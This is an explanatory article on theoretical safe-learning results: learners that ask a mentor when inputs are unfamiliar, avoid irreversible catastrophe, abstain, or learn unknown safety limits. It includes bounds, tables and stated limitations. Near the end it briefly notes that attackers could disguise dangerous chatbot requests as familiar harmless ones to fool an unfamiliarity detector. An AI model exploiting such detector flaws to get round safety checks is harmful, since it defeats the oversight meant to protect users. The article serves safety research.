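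If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. If there are also many more rounds than sections, the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate. For example, with a million rounds of random inputs, 1,000 questions, L = 1 and about 31,600 sections, the learner takes the wrong action in about 484,000 rounds, at an average risk of about 1 in 126,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent, while the mentor's is 100 per cent.

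### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The coin flips allow any combination of safe actions, so the VC dimension of the possible policies grows with the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that meets one of two conditions:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs.
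- The class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. The adversary then chooses only a distribution for each input, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. This stops the adversary from aiming every input at the narrow gap around a cut-off.

With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite pool of policies, like the pool of experts for noisy labels. For Littlestone dimension d, at most (eT/d)^d policies are enough.
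2. In each round, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability p, and lowers the weight of every policy in the pool that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and checks which action that policy proposes.
4. It then searches its stored inputs for the nearest one at which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is further away than a set radius, the algorithm asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

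The random questions limit how often the algorithm is wrong. If one of the N policies in the pool always agrees with the mentor, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most (2/p²) ln N. The distance test limits how much payoff each mistake loses. When the algorithm acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action at an input within the radius, so by local generalization the payoff is at most L times the radius below the mentor's. The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L times the radius.

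The distance test also leads to only a limited number of questions. Some come when the proposed action is wrong, and the limit on wrong proposals covers these. The rest come when the proposal is right but no stored input with that action is close enough. For each action, the inputs that lead to these questions must be more than the radius apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in a bounded space.

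### How quickly the risk falls

Plaut and colleagues set the radius to T^(−2/(2n+1)). The number of mistakes then grows at most like T^(1/(2n+1)) log T, but the cost of each one falls faster. For Littlestone dimension d, the regret is of order

d · L · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · (d log T + D^n), where D is the largest distance between two inputs.

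The constants in the proof give concrete limits for a simple case with one numerical input between 0 and 1, d = 1 and L = 1:

| Rounds | Expected mistakes, at most | Added risk of catastrophe, at most | Share of rounds with a question, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 43,000 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 trillion | 573,000 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The added risk is the total over the whole game, so in the last row a learner that makes hundreds of thousands of mistakes is still almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe.

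Both bounds shrink much more slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With n = 10 and ignoring logarithms, halving the bound on regret takes about 2 million times as many rounds, and halving the bound on the share of questions takes about 4 trillion times as many.

### Cheap mistakes and fatal ones

A finite Littlestone dimension isn't always necessary. Cut-offs of unlimited precision have infinite dimension, but under local generalization, mistakes close to the true cut-off do very little harm.

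Plaut and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, for inputs that are single numbers. It divides the number line into short intervals, asks one question in each, and repeats the mentor's action throughout the interval. After using an interval for a certain number of rounds, it splits the interval in half and asks again where necessary. For a single cut-off, a million rounds and L = 1, it can keep the added risk below 1 per cent with at most 100,000 questions. The first algorithm has a weaker guarantee for a class of dimension 1. It remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a guarantee like the second algorithm's when an adversary chooses the inputs.

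Local generalization, however, is hard to do without. Plaut and colleagues prove that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, a learner that rarely asks can't succeed in general, even with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. A small Littlestone dimension doesn't help either. Suppose a million different requests arrive once each, the mentor would refuse one of them, and any wrong answer is fatal. The class of possible mentor policies has Littlestone dimension 1, but a learner that asks about 1,000 requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of asking about the one the mentor would refuse.

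The theorem therefore doesn't cover every pivotal decision that Taylor worried about. It protects the learner when a dangerous case looks unfamiliar, but assumes that no routine-looking case can be fatal.

### Environments with no way back

The first model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the learner's actions led to those inputs. A learner that had ruined its situation would thus be compared with a mentor in the same ruined situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the learner and one by the mentor. It uses Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and it allows states from which there is no return. The learner now has to earn reward as well as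 avoid disaster.

Without help, this is impossible to guarantee. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, the learner can only guess. With a mentor and local generalization, Plaut and colleagues build a suitable learner in three steps:

1. They start with a learner that sees the correct action in every round, such as one that makes at most d mistakes on a class of Littlestone dimension d. If it asks at random about k times in T rounds and learns only from those answers, it makes at most about dT/k mistakes.
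2. They add the distance test, which keeps the cost of each mistake low.
3. They prove that any learner with a good enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1)·R.

The third step splits the shortfall into the part that comes from the learner reaching worse states than the mentor and the part that comes from it acting worse in the states it reaches. This step limits the first part by treating the probability of moving into a given set of states as a payoff. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for all of these payoffs at once.

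Over T rounds, the shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so both approach 0 per round. For the original catastrophe problem, the new method needs fewer questions than the 2024 algorithm, but its regret falls slightly more slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+2)).

### Pessimism and abstention

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use no distance measure in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent assigns probabilities to many possible environments and usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

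A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below. With L = 199, a 1 per cent chance of receiving −199 forever triggers this, even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn strategies it wouldn't have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3+ε) for any ε > 0.

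By their safety theorem, if a short computer program can recognise a certain kind of event, the agent won't cause such an event through its own choices before a mentor has caused one. The theorem doesn't cover harmful events that only a long program can recognise. It also requires the true environment to be among those the agent considers. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer can run exactly.

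A mentor may not always be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The policy works well on familiar inputs, but elsewhere its reward can be arbitrarily negative. The learner tries the policy only on inputs within a distance of ln T from the most familiar one, and stops using it in any small region where the results show that it does harm. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, this distance is about 14, so if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected loss from one trial is at most about 14, which is bad but recoverable.

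If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the learner's average regret approaches 0. But Liaw and Plaut also prove that no such guarantee is possible if every input is very far from the familiar ones, because the learner has no safe way to experiment. Without a mentor, the learner has to survive some bad outcomes to learn from them.

### Learning an unknown safety limit

Another way to replace the mentor is to measure how close each action comes to a safety limit. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) requires the learner to stay within an unknown limit in every round, with high probability. The learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe. After each action, it receives a noisy measurement of the quantity that the limit restricts.

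For example, suppose a robot's strain is its speed times the unknown weight of its load, and the strain must not exceed 1. If the weight is between 0.5 and 2, speeds up to 0.5 are certainly safe and speeds up to 2 might be. Measurements at low speed may show that the weight is between 0.9 and 1.1. Speeds up to about 0.91 are then certainly safe, and speeds up to about 1.11 might be.

Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm keeps track of both sets. An ordinary online learner recommends an action from the larger set, and the algorithm converts it into one from the smaller set, for instance by reducing the speed. As the measurements improve, the two sets move closer together and the conversion reduces performance less.

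The difficulty here depends on how much the learner can find out from actions it already knows to be safe. Littlestone's dimension instead counts the wrong predictions that an adversary can force, so Sridharan and Yoo use two other measures. The first is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of cases in which, for each new case, some two candidate constraints nearly agree on all the earlier cases but differ noticeably on the new one. For constraints with d unknown coefficients and accuracy ε, it is at most of order d log(1/ε).

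The second measure compares the loss from acting cautiously with the information that the cautious action provides. If this measure stays large on average, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to 0. This would happen if the strain at each speed were unrelated to the strain at other speeds, because measuring the strain at speed 0.5 would give no information about the strain at 0.6. For linear constraints like the robot's, the regret grows only like √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier method.

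This approach works when safety depends on something measurable. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can measure how close an answer came to being dangerous.

### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees of Plaut, Zhu and Russell are only as good as the mentor. A mentor who is 99.99 per cent safe in each round will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million rounds, so matching that mentor is of little use. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. The mentor must also be available before the learner acts, which could mean up to 123,000 times in the million-round example. Finally, the mentor must follow one fixed policy, so the model doesn't cover two doctors who would treat the same patient differently, just as a single reward function can't represent users who disagree about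 which of two answers is better.

The learner needs to measure distances to earlier inputs correctly, though it doesn't need to know L or the coordinates of each input. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Attackers could exploit any flaw in a chatbot's detector by making a dangerous request look like a familiar harmless one.

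Finally, the learner must know a class that contains the mentor's policy and has a finite, preferably small, dimension. Nobody has identified such a class for human judgements about dangerous requests. Even when the dimension is small, the 2024 algorithm can require too much computation, because it keeps a weight for every policy in its pool. For Littlestone dimension 3 and a million rounds, the bound on the pool's size is about 740 quadrillion policies.
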